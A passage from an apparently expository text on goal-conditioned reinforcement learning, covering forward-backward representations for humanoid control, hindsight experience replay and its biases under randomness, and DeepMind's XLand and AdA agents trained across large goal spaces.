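F describes where the agent will go from (s, a), B describes how the agent can get to (s′, a′), and ρ is how often that pair occurs in the data. F and B each return d numbers. The vector z, also d numbers long, selects a policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z in every state. Training uses recorded moves and random values of z, but no rewards. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), FB's main advantage over successor features is that it needs no separate objective for learning the features.

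When a reward function arrives, the agent computes its goal vector as an average over the data:

z = average of r(s, a) · B(s, a)

Suppose d is 2 and the sample has three moves, with B = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and rewards 3, 0 and 6. Then z is (3 + 0 + 6, 0 + 0 + 6)/3 = (3, 2). If the goal is a known state and action, z is B for that pair, and no sample is needed. Subtracting multiples of B for forbidden places from z makes the agent avoid them, and adding the vectors of two targets sends it to the nearer one.

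This can work because, if F and B are exact, F(s, a, z) · z is the true action value, for this reward, of the policy that z selects. That policy takes the action with the highest such value in every state, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy. Touati and Ollivier prove this for any bounded reward function. If the networks' average error is ε, the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

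In the exact version, the vector's length d must be at least the number of state-action pairs, as Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026). For the sixteen-square grid, that minimum is 64 numbers, as many as it takes to list the reward for every pair or to store a Q-table for one goal. A vector that can express every reward exactly therefore saves no space, but FB still avoids separate learning for each reward because the same networks serve them all.

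Shorter vectors work if the agent only has to handle some rewards. Touati and Ollivier argue that 2n numbers are enough for navigation on an n-dimensional grid, or 4 on a two-dimensional grid. In their four-room maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, because a short vector blurs rewards that differ only locally. In Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen, an agent could navigate with about 100 numbers. Success rates rose with d, and at the best length they tried, the agent matched a goal-conditioned method with hindsight relabeling. However, they had trained B only on Ms. Pacman's position, so z could not represent a reward that depended on anything else.

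### Humanoids that take a vector as their goal

Several recent systems use FB to control humanoid bodies. One is Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained to move a simulated body with 23 powered joints in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. FB with a short vector tends to collapse to a few policies of little use, so they added a second training objective that favours movements like those in 29 hours of human motion capture. The same kind of vector z can stand for a reward function, a pose or a recorded movement.

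The first version has 25 million weights and a larger one has 288 million. Even a goal vector of 1,000 numbers, about ten times as long as the one that allowed navigation in Ms. Pacman, would be 0.004% the size of the smaller network. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared both versions with specialist networks that they trained from scratch for each reward, pose or movement.

| Test | Specialist for each task | Meta Motivo, 25 million weights | Meta Motivo, 288 million weights |
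|---|---|---|---|
| 45 reward functions, average total | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| 50 poses, success | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Unseen movements, success in tracking | 94% | 83% | 84% |

Averaged over the individual reward functions, the smaller version of Meta Motivo reached 61% of the specialists' score and the larger one 72%. These scores may understate how well Meta Motivo did. Fifty people who watched clips judged that the smaller version and the specialists completed the reward tasks about equally often, and they found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons.

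Switching to a new reward function took about ten seconds, with seven spent computing the reward for recorded states and three computing z. A 300-step episode then took two seconds. A planning method that searched for good actions in the simulator scored about 18% higher but needed at least 30 minutes per episode.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a real robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. One network could make the robot dance, hold a pose, walk at a given speed or sit down, depending on z. The robot also got back up after people pulled it to the ground. The tests on the real robot were mostly demonstrations. In simulation, the researchers compared the network with an idealized version that received full information about the body and faced no random variation in the physics. The network was about 2% worse at tracking movements, 11% worse at reaching poses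 and 26% worse on reward functions.

Part of the loss on rewards may come from computing z, because each random sample of recorded states gives a slightly different vector for the same reward function. For one of two reward functions that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few vectors produced very poor behaviour. For another, different samples led the robot to raise its arm in visibly different ways. A reward function may therefore not reliably produce one behaviour, even if a programmer can write it in one line.

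### Where forward-backward representations fall short

Zheng and colleagues raise two theoretical problems. First, if d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the estimated values are arbitrarily wrong for some reward functions, however large the networks are. These may not include the rewards people care about. Second, F is trained to predict the future under a policy that is itself computed from F, so each update to F also changes its training target. The standard proof that value learning converges therefore does not apply, and whether FB converges is an open question.

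To test this, they trained FB on a problem with three states and three actions, small enough that they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, its predictions still had clear errors. They also tried a simpler method, *one-step FB*, which learns F only for the policy that produced the data. Its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps, but it had an easier target to learn.

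One-step FB does what the robot did in the room with cups and balls. It predicts the future under one old policy, then picks the best action for the new goal. This simpler method did better than full FB in eight of ten test environments, and its scores were about 1.4 times as high on average, even though full FB is supposed to provide a different policy for each goal. With a simulated four-legged robot, one-step FB scored 645 and full FB scored 246. At least in these tests, full FB gained little from its ability to represent a separate policy for every goal.

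Both versions did badly at reaching goals. With an ant in a large maze, FB succeeded in 25% of attempts and one-step FB in 30%. Contrastive RL, which trains specifically on reaching states, succeeded in 83% in Dutenhefner and colleagues' comparison, but the two papers trained their networks differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With a single cube to move, FB succeeded in 2% of attempts and one-step FB in 3%, against 30% for the best method that Zheng and colleagues tested. They suspect that FB does badly when the reward is for one exact state because z then depends only on B's output for that state.

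Poor data causes further errors. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that FB can misjudge actions missing from the data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in a simple maze. As the data got scarcer and worse, FB predicted higher values while the agent's actual rewards stayed low, so an operator relying on the predictions would have trusted the worst policies most.

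Some objectives suit FB poorly. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the best policy chooses between actions at random. FB always takes the action with the highest value, so it may fail to produce that policy even if its networks are exact.

### What a short goal vector leaves out

The length of the vector depends on which goals it has to distinguish. If the features on the four-by-four grid are just the row number and the column number, two weights define infinitely many reward functions, but no choice of w makes an inner square the best place to stay, because each reward function is highest at a corner or along an edge, or is the same everywhere. FB has a similar limitation. If d is 10, ten numbers have to represent the rewards of 64 state-action pairs, so there are at least 54 independent ways to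 change the rewards without changing z or the agent's behavior.

The number of entries in a goal vector is also a poor measure of how much information it holds, since one 32-bit number can distinguish about four billion goals. Someone could train a thousand separate policies, combine them in one large network and select among them with a single input. The goal vector would then have only one entry, but each goal would use its own thousandth of the weights, and adding a goal would require another policy. You therefore can't tell from the length of the goal vector whether a network shares weights between goals.

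The count should also include whatever produces the vector. Meta Motivo's B network turns a body state of 358 numbers into z, and it could learn to do this only from the same experience from which F learned how the body moves. Specifying a task by reward also requires recorded states and a program that scores them. Instructions in words require another system. *OMG* (2026), which translates language, audio or human movements into motions for a robot to follow, describes what Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero have learned as mainly basic movements, close to motor level.

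Li and colleagues' experiment with a heavier robot shows how much changing the vector z can help when the network has already learned the skill. They attached a 4-kilogram load to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original z, it lost its balance within 5 seconds. With a better z, found by searching in simulation without changing any weights, it stood for more than 15 seconds. The network had trained on bodies with randomly varied masses, so it had probably already learned to balance under similar loads. Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements close to the ground, which are far from its motion-capture data. It also cannot handle objects, whatever the z, because it senses only its own body.

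## Hindsight relabeling: learning about many goals from one attempt

A Fetch arm that moves at random almost never pushes a box to within a few centimetres of a given target. It gets a reward of −1 at nearly every step, so it can't learn from the rewards which movements are better. Adding a goal input to the network doesn't solve this, because the arm gets the same −1 for nearly every target it tries. But if the arm hits the box at all, the attempt shows how to push the box to where it stopped.

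Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this observation in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER). They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm would learn almost nothing from the miss, but the player can still learn how to hit a net placed slightly further to the right.

### Replacing the goal after the attempt

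During an attempt, the agent stores each move in a memory called a replay buffer, together with the goal and the reward. HER then stores the same moves again, with a goal the attempt did reach and rewards recomputed for that goal. The agent trains on moves drawn at random from the buffer and treats both versions alike.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. After four moves the agent ends on 0110, so HER replaces the target with 0110.

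| Move | Row after the move | Reward for 1111 | Reward for 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

The relabeled attempt succeeds, but it takes four moves where two would have been enough. An algorithm that copied it would learn the detour. Q-learning avoids this because it uses only one recorded move at a time and estimates the value of the best continuation, whether or not the attempt followed it. If γ is 0.98 and those estimates are correct, flipping bit 1 first has a value of −2.94 for the target 0110, while flipping bit 3 first has a value of −1, so the agent can learn from the attempt that its first move was a mistake.

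HER needs an off-policy algorithm because an on-policy one learns from the behaviour of the policy it is improving, and a policy aiming for 0110 would not have made these moves.

Reusing the moves is valid because the goal affects which action the agent chooses, but not what the action does. Flipping bit 3 turns 1000 into 1010 whatever the agent was trying to reach. Kaelbling's all-goals updating relied on the same fact, but it corrected the entries for every goal after every move. With 50 bits, or a box that can be anywhere on a table, there are far too many goals for that, so HER uses only a few.

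### From 13 bits to 50

Without relabeling, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) could solve the bit problem only up to 13 bits. At that size there are 8,192 possible rows, and an attempt visits at most 14 of them, so a random agent hits its target no more than about once in 600 attempts. With relabeling, DQN easily solved 50 bits, which has about a million billion possible rows. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of those targets, so the network had presumably learned something like a general rule, such as flipping the bits that differ. Andrychowicz and colleagues say a bonus for visiting new rows would not have achieved this, because there are too many rows to explore.

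They then trained a simulated Fetch arm to push a box, slide a puck and carry a box to a point in the air. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabeling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Success meant finishing within 7 centimetres of the target for the box and 20 centimetres for the puck. They also ran the carrying policy on a physical robot. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials at first, and in all 5 after they retrained it with small random errors added to its observations.

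Designers often deal with rare rewards by giving the agent partial credit, such as for moving the box closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, and DDPG failed on every task with each one, with or without relabeling. The arm lost reward when it pushed the box the wrong way, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box.

### Choosing among 1,275 pairs

Each attempt in the robot experiments had 50 steps and covered one second of simulated movement. Any step can be paired with any goal that the attempt reached at or after that step. The first step has 50 such goals, the second has 49, and the last has one, so one attempt gives 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 pairs.

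Many of these pairs are nearly redundant, because the box hardly moves between steps. If the arm never touches the box, all 1,275 pairs contain the same goal, which the box already met at the start. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful pairs relabeling can produce from an attempt, and early in training the actual number can be close to zero.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing replacement goals:

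- *final* uses the goal reached at the end of the attempt
- *future* picks k goals at random from those reached later in the same attempt
- *episode* picks k goals from anywhere in the same attempt
- *random* picks k goals from everything the agent has reached in training so far.

All strategies except *random* solved pushing and carrying almost perfectly, and k made little difference. Only *future* also solved sliding almost perfectly. It worked best with k at 4 or 8, meaning the buffer held four or eight relabeled copies of each original move. Larger values made performance worse because too little of the data still had its original goal.

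The weak results for *random* make sense, since most goals from other attempts were far from anything reached in this one, and relabeling with them produces another row of −1s. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a broader range of tasks, including some with informative rewards at every step. Relabeling each attempt with a few carefully chosen tasks worked better than relabeling it with many random ones.

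### When many goals are easier than one

Andrychowicz and colleagues also repeated the robot experiments with the same target in every attempt. HER still did much better than DDPG alone, but it learned more slowly than with varied targets. They therefore recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

This result concerns training, one of the five costs of adding a goal. The additional targets reduced the experience the agent needed, probably because they made the arm's behaviour more varied. Relabeling gave the network many goals to learn from in both versions of the experiment, so the difference came from what the arm was trying to do. An arm that always aims at one point tends to push the box in the same direction, so its attempts cover less of the table.

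The extra targets added no parameters either. Based on the researchers' description, the policy network had about 9,000 weights, 192 of which connected directly to the three numbers that specify the target.

But each experiment used only one kind of target, so none tested whether an arm trained to push could learn to grasp without extra training.

### Knowing which goals a state satisfies

To relabel an attempt, HER needs a function that takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. This is easy for the Fetch tasks because the simulator supplies the box's coordinates. The physical robot required a separate network, trained to find the box in camera images. If the goals are instructions in words, something has to describe what the agent actually did.

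Passing through a goal may also not be enough. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) give the example of an object that slides across the target without stopping, which they count as a failure. If HER relabels such an attempt with a point on the object's path, the reward is 0 for a moment and then −1 again. The agent can learn the difference between passing and stopping only if training accounts for what happens after the object reaches the goal.

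HER also assumes that the agent receives its goal as an input. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) studies agents that must infer a hidden goal by exploring over several attempts. Giving each attempt its own replacement goal fails here, because the part of the network that infers the goal needs several pieces of evidence about the same goal. Packer and colleagues therefore grouped the data so that all the moves in a group shared a replacement goal. With only a reward for success, their agents did about as well as agents trained with more informative, hand-designed rewards.

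### Goals that no attempt has reached

Relabeling produces no successes for a goal until some attempt reaches it. In the carrying task the target was in the air, and an arm that moves at random rarely grasps a box, so nearly all the replacement goals would have been on the table. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train this task only by starting half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air. This fits their view of HER as an automatic curriculum, in which the agent first learns goals it reaches by accident and then, as it improves, reaches harder ones.

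*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to learn more from the same attempts. Many methods combine relabeling with imitation, so the policy copies the recorded action that led from a state to a replacement goal. If no attempt has gone from state s to goal g, there is no action to copy. GCHR fills this gap with actions for other goals. It takes several goals the agent visited during an attempt, computes what a slightly older copy of the policy would do in s to reach each of them, and averages the results. Training then pulls the policy for g towards this mixture, while still favouring actions with a high estimated value for g.

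The table compares GCHR with SAC, the algorithm on which Lei and colleagues built it. SAC resembles DDPG, but its policy keeps some randomness.

| Task (success in %) | SAC | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, reaching | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm, carrying | 1.8 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Arm, pushing | 3.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Hand, placing the fingertips | 0.0 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

HER's 9% success rate on pushing is far below the near-perfect result from 2017. Lei and colleagues were studying how much an agent learns from limited experience, so they probably trained their agents for much less time. If so, GCHR reduces the number of attempts the agent needs, but the table doesn't show whether GCHR can eventually learn anything that HER can't.

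For GCHR, Lei and colleagues also assume that an agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that both states are about equally far from other goals. Not every task meets this assumption. A puck at rest in front of the arm and a puck sliding past the same point at full speed satisfy the same goal, but the arm may be unable to hit the second one again. The borrowed actions also come from goals that the agent has already visited, so they are unlikely to include a grasp if the agent has never grasped anything.

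### Learning from several recorded steps at once

Relabeled rewards spread slowly. A success first changes the value of the last move, then the value of the move before it, and so on. Some methods speed this up by adding the rewards from several recorded steps and estimating the rest. But the agent took those steps for some other goal, so the sum can include a detour that a policy for the replacement goal would have avoided. This error can grow with the number of steps. Wu and Chen found that it builds up both on the way to the goal and in the estimates for states at the goal, where the agent still has to learn to stay. The error can also help when the recorded steps are better than those the current policy would take. By favouring such steps and limiting the error at the goal, they could add the rewards from ten steps at a time.

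When an algorithm adds up steps, it also matters where an attempt really ended. Recordings often stop because of a time limit or a full disk, even though the robot carried on. If an algorithm treats such a cut as the end of the task, it leaves out all the −1s that would have followed and rates the states just before the cut too highly. In *SegBench-GC*, Shams (2026) inserted 35,000 arbitrary cuts into recordings from a simple maze, without changing the moves or the way the algorithm chose goals. Success was 50.5% without the cuts, 19.1% when the algorithm treated them as endings, and 39.1% when it instead estimated what would have come after each cut. The first figure averages only three training runs, and the other two average nine each. With a second algorithm on a button puzzle, treating the cuts as endings reduced success from 58.5% to 0.3%.

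### When the outcome was luck

The goal an agent pursues doesn't affect what its actions do, but HER chooses the replacement goal based on the outcome. This causes no error if the environment is deterministic. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proved that HER's updates are then correct on average, as long as the agent can reach every goal from every state. The paper also showed that HER can fail badly when outcomes are partly random.

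Blier and Ollivier's counterexample adds one action to any environment with a finite number of states. The action moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there. On the sixteen-square grid, this jump has about a 6% chance of reaching any given goal. But wherever the robot lands, relabeling records the jump as a success for that square. With four relabeled copies for every original, and original goals spread evenly over the grid, about 81% of the jumps stored for a given goal appear to reach it. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for arriving, jumping then looks better than walking to any goal more than three moves away. In Blier and Ollivier's version, the agent learns to jump every time. They propose methods without this bias, but these learn less efficiently than HER in environments without randomness.

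*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the error as survivorship bias. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by a long, safe route or by a shorter one across a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it for good. If the square stops the robot, the attempt never reaches the far side, so it can't supply a replacement goal there. The relabeled data for goals on the far side therefore contain only successful crossings. HER learned to take the short route and reached the goal less often than ordinary Q-learning.

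Their correction mixes relabeled goals with random ones, so that the data also includes failed crossings, and then reweights each example. Suppose half of the goals are random and half are relabeled. A quarter of the crossings succeed with random goals and all of them succeed with relabeled goals, so 62.5% succeed overall. If each success counts 0.4 times and each failure counts twice, the weighted success rate is 0.625 × 0.4 = 25%, which is the true rate.

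The program has to learn these weights by estimating how often each goal would come up as a replacement. Weights far from 1 make training erratic, so Schramm and colleagues capped them. A tight cap gave the best performance, but a looser one was needed to make the remaining bias negligible. On a range of simulated robots, their method counteracted the bias and needed no more experience than HER.

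### Misleading paths in recorded data

An agent that learns offline cannot test a tempting route and discover that it usually fails, as an agent that can still explore might. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the recordings contain lucky successes. They used mazes from *OGBench* with two "black holes" that send the agent to one of three exits at random. An exit can be a dead end from which the agent cannot reach some goals.

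| Maze with black holes (success in %) | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | HIQL | Bae and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 53 | 35 | 42 | 90 |
| Ant, short recordings | 24 | 17 | 36 | 92 |
| Point | 45 | 4 | 18 | 99 |
| Point, short recordings | 44 | 9 | 34 | 98 |

Bae and colleagues built their method on HIQL, which, like HER, takes many of its training goals from later in the same recording. When HIQL learns values, it also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected, so relabeling is probably not the only reason its value estimates are optimistic.

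Bae and colleagues' method trains a model to predict the next five moves from each recorded state. It places landmarks where the predictions are most uncertain, which tends to be near the black holes and other points where recordings diverge. For a given goal, it rates each link between landmarks by all the places the recordings went afterwards, and rules out any link that might lead to a dead end. It then searches for the best route and gives the policy one landmark at a time. When the researchers replaced these ratings with ordinary distance estimates, average success in the ant mazes with black holes fell from 91% to 44%. The routes chosen that way tended to go through the black holes, and in the examples they examined, the agent reached its goal only about a third of the time.

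The method still includes a black hole in the route if the goal requires it. Because the ratings depend on the goal, the program has to recompute them and search for a new route whenever the goal changes. A policy with only a goal input avoids that computation, but in these mazes it would be much more likely to rely on a lucky exit.

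## Agents trained across very large goal spaces

In most of the experiments on hindsight relabeling, an agent learned one kind of goal, such as pushing a box to a point on a table. DeepMind trained agents on a much wider range of goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates both the surroundings and the goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that trained on 700,000 different XLand games and then played new ones without further training.

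### Building worlds and goals

The generator builds the ground of each world from tiles, which include ramps and flat floors at six heights. It fills the grid one position at a time with tiles that fit their neighbours, then adds objects and up to three players. A 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts before objects are added. Each player sees the world through a first-person camera, can pick things up, and has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.

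Goals in XLand consist of *predicates*, statements about the world that are true or false at any moment. The predicates use four relations: being near something (within a metre), seeing it, holding it, and being on a floor of a given colour. Applying these relations to nine objects, two players and five floor colours gives 212 predicates. A goal can negate predicates, join up to three of them with "and" to form an option, and join up to three options with "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent earns 1 point for every time step in which at least one option is true. An episode has 900 steps and lasts two minutes.

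A game gives each player a goal, which the other players cannot see. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. Stooke and colleagues estimate that XLand allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games, so 700,000 games are a tiny sample. But each of the 212 predicates appears in at least 3,300 of those games on average. The researchers kept the test games out of training, along with any game that differed from a test game only in its colours. The test games still combine familiar predicates in new ways, so good results don't show that the agent could handle a new relation.

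### How the network uses the goal

Much of the XLand agent's network runs without access to the goal. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, summarizes the agent's observations as a list of numbers. A separate part of the network turns the goal into an embedding. An *attention* module then compares this embedding with the summary and gives more weight to the parts that matter for the goal. The agent uses the result to choose its action. The network also learns to predict which of the goal's predicates are currently true, and the attention module uses these predictions.

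The module repeats this calculation for each option in the goal. If a goal is "A or B", its value under the best policy can't be lower than the value of A alone, because the agent can ignore B. The designers therefore made the network switch to an option's representation when it estimates a higher value for that option than for the whole goal. In one test, an agent was about to take a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Putting the pyramid near the sphere was another of its options. The estimated value of that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

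This design separates knowledge about the world from knowledge about the goal more clearly than an ordinary network with a goal input does. Each option in a goal also adds a little computation to every decision.

### Selecting tasks and training in generations

Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little because they are too easy or too hard. Before training on a task, the system therefore ran ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a player that moved at random. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored very highly but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The thresholds for these three conditions changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel with different thresholds, and the system periodically replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones.

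Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way. Each new generation began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous one, a technique called *distillation*. To encourage exploration, the first two generations were rewarded for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward.

Scores in different games aren't comparable, so the researchers divided each one by the score of the best mixture of reference agents. They then looked at each agent's 10th percentile, the score it equals or exceeds on 90% of tasks, because an average could hide complete failure on a small group of tasks.

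| Result on test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

In an experiment modelled on the third generation, removing task selection lowered the 10th percentile score by about 65%. In early training, agents without either task selection or the reward for undoing goals learned nothing useful. A large supply of goals was therefore not enough, because the agent also needed a way to find the few it could learn from at each stage.

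### What the XLand agent could and couldn't do

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 world-game pairs with seven opponents or partners. The final agent earned some reward on every task that the researchers judged possible for a human. The other tasks included some that required an uncooperative opponent to hold an object. Earning some reward takes only one rewarded step out of 900, but the 10th percentile score shows that the agent usually did much better.

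Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65% of the best possible score. In one world, its target was on a high floor with no ramp up to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab and walked up it. It may have been looking for a ramp, or just have learned to move things about when it was stuck.

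The agent failed completely on some other tasks. When a chasm separated it from an object it had to approach, it fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had no such traps. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, or lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor. The goals were ordinary XLand goals, such as being near an object, but the agent had not learned how to reach them in those circumstances.

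### Changing the goal during an episode

In training, an agent's goal input stayed the same throughout an episode. Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of changing it on 500 test tasks with one-predicate goals. They gave the agent one goal for the equivalent of half a normal episode, then replaced it with another and measured its score over a full episode's length. The agent scored almost the same as one whose memory they wiped when the goal changed, so pursuing the first goal had not made it noticeably worse at the second. However, the goals were simple, and the other player stood still.

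The researchers also examined the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes. They grouped similar patterns of activity and checked whether the groups predicted facts about the game with at least 80% accuracy. The recurrent network's activity showed whether the agent was holding something, but the goal embedding did not. The goal embedding showed how many options the goal had, but the attention module's output did not. The attention module's output showed whether the agent was currently earning reward, which the agent had to infer from its observations and goal because it never received the reward as an input.

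The network represented whether the predicates were true for the option the agent was pursuing. Stooke and colleagues couldn't find the same information for all the predicates in the goal. Grouping activity in this way is a coarse test and could miss information the network holds. Still, the results suggest that the goal affects which facts the later parts of the network represent, as well as which action the agent chooses.

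### AdA: unfamiliar rules as well as new goals

DeepMind's next system, AdA ("Adaptive Agent"), also had to handle changes in the dynamics. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, when a black cube is near a yellow sphere, a rule might replace both with a purple cube. The agent receives a description of the rules, but a task can hide some or all of it. In one test, the agent had to hold a black cube in a world that started with none. One hidden rule created the cube and another destroyed its ingredients.

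*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives π(a | h, g) as a general formula for a policy of this kind. The policy chooses an action a based on the goal or task g and the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. The agent receives g but must work out the rules of its environment from h.

AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA's memory does not, so it can try one combination of objects, see it fail and try another. Its weights stay fixed throughout the trials. AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials, drawn from a pool of 25 billion tasks. As in XLand, the system concentrated on tasks of suitable difficulty. It kept an archive of tasks where AdA's value estimates were still least accurate in the last trial, and replaced them as better candidates were found.

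AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. It also improved about as quickly as people did. On 30 hand-written tasks, the median scores of both AdA and 100 human players rose with the number of trials. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the humans reported lag in the game. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. Human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks, but didn't enable it to solve tasks like this one.

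### How many bits a goal takes

Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates. Bauer and colleagues estimate that their goals and rules combine into at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, so picking one takes at least log₂ 10⁴⁰ ≈ 133 bits.

Most of those bits describe rules. An AdA goal is a single predicate, possibly negated, that relates two things. With 4 relations, 12 kinds of object and up to 2 players, there are at most 2 × 4 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 goals, so 11 bits are enough to name one. The 10⁴⁰ tasks therefore differ mainly in their environments and share a fairly short list of goals. The original XLand had far more goals because it could combine predicates.

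| Item | Number of possibilities | Bits to name one |
|---|---|---|
| AdA goal | At most 1,568 | 11 |
| XLand goal | About 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| XLand two-player game | About 10³⁷ | 123 |
| AdA goal with its rules | About 10⁴⁰ | 133 |

The version of AdA that trained alone has 353 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 11.3 billion bits, about 85 million times as many as the description of a task, which would fit in the space of five weights.

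The goal is more than a negligible part of the agent, because 11 bits pick one out only for a system that already has the list of goals and knows what each entry means. AdA's network turns a goal into an embedding of eight numbers, using layers with fewer than 1,000 weights by a rough count. The meaning of "near a black cube" lies elsewhere, in the vision layers that recognize a black cube, the memory of where the agent last saw one, and the ability to walk there. These take up much of the rest of the network, and other goals use them too.

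Suppose a designer adds a fifth relation to XLand, such as one object being heavier than another. The list of predicates would grow from 212 to fewer than 300, which adds less than half a bit per predicate to the code for a goal. But the agent would still have to learn to tell which object is heavier, perhaps by lifting them. The number of bits measures how hard it is to choose among goals the agent already understands, so it is almost no help in predicting how much the agent must learn to pursue a new kind of goal.

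### Whether goals help or hinder one another

AdA's results suggest that, across all tasks, the benefits of sharing one network outweighed the interference between goals. Bauer and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on a pool of 200 million tasks and on the pool of 25 billion. Both sizes scored higher on unseen tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger network gained more. The larger network seems to have overfit to the smaller pool.

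Varying the number of trials in training did no measurable harm either. When AdA had only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials. But neither comparison measures interference directly, which would require adding a group of goals and checking performance on the old ones. A higher score across many unseen tasks could hide losses on some of them.

Scores also rose fairly steadily with the size of the main part of the network, which ranged from 6 million to 265 million weights. The increase was especially clear at the 20th percentile, among the tasks where AdA did worst. This is consistent with small networks lacking the capacity to handle all the tasks at once, although larger networks may also simply learn better from the same experience.

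Larger networks did better only with suitable training. A network with 265 million weights in its main part did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It overtook the smaller one only when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a small, already trained teacher, a method called distillation. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the researchers included the teacher's experience in the total. They suspect that agents pick up poor internal representations early in training and have trouble getting rid of them. The largest network was also not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

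Goals compete for training time. An agent that drew its tasks evenly from the pool did much worse than AdA because it spent so much of its experience on tasks that taught it little. Doing something useful on every task can also conflict with doing any of them well. XLand's second generation earned reward on 91% of tasks but had a low 10th percentile score, partly because its reward for undoing goals gave it no reason to stay in a rewarding state. In later generations, one agent could replace another only if it did at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. This prevented the population from raising its median while its weakest results declined, but an agent could still get worse at individual tasks.

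### Generalists against specialists

Stooke and colleagues compared three agents on a selection of the handwritten tasks: the general XLand agent, the same agent after another 100 million steps of training on the task being tested, and a specialist trained from scratch on that task alone for 100 million steps. The figures below are shares of 900 points. On most tasks no agent can score all 900, because it needs time to reach the objects, so the figures understate how close each agent came to the best possible score.

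| Agent | Share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Specialist from scratch | 9% |
| General agent | 39% |
| General agent after extra training | 77% |

The specialist earned no reward on most of the tasks. This shows how much the general agent's earlier training can reduce the experience it needs on a new task, but it is a weak test of what specialists can achieve, because the general agent had already trained for billions of steps. A specialist trained for a similar number of steps might have beaten it.

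The second and third rows show more about what the agent loses by being general. Training on one task roughly doubled the score, so the general agent had been missing at least half of the reward it could have earned. Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as widely applicable rather than ideal for any particular task. Extra training also taught it an easier version of the task in which it had to lead another player onto a floor. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing, but its 100 million steps amount to about 154 days of play at XLand's 7.5 steps per second.

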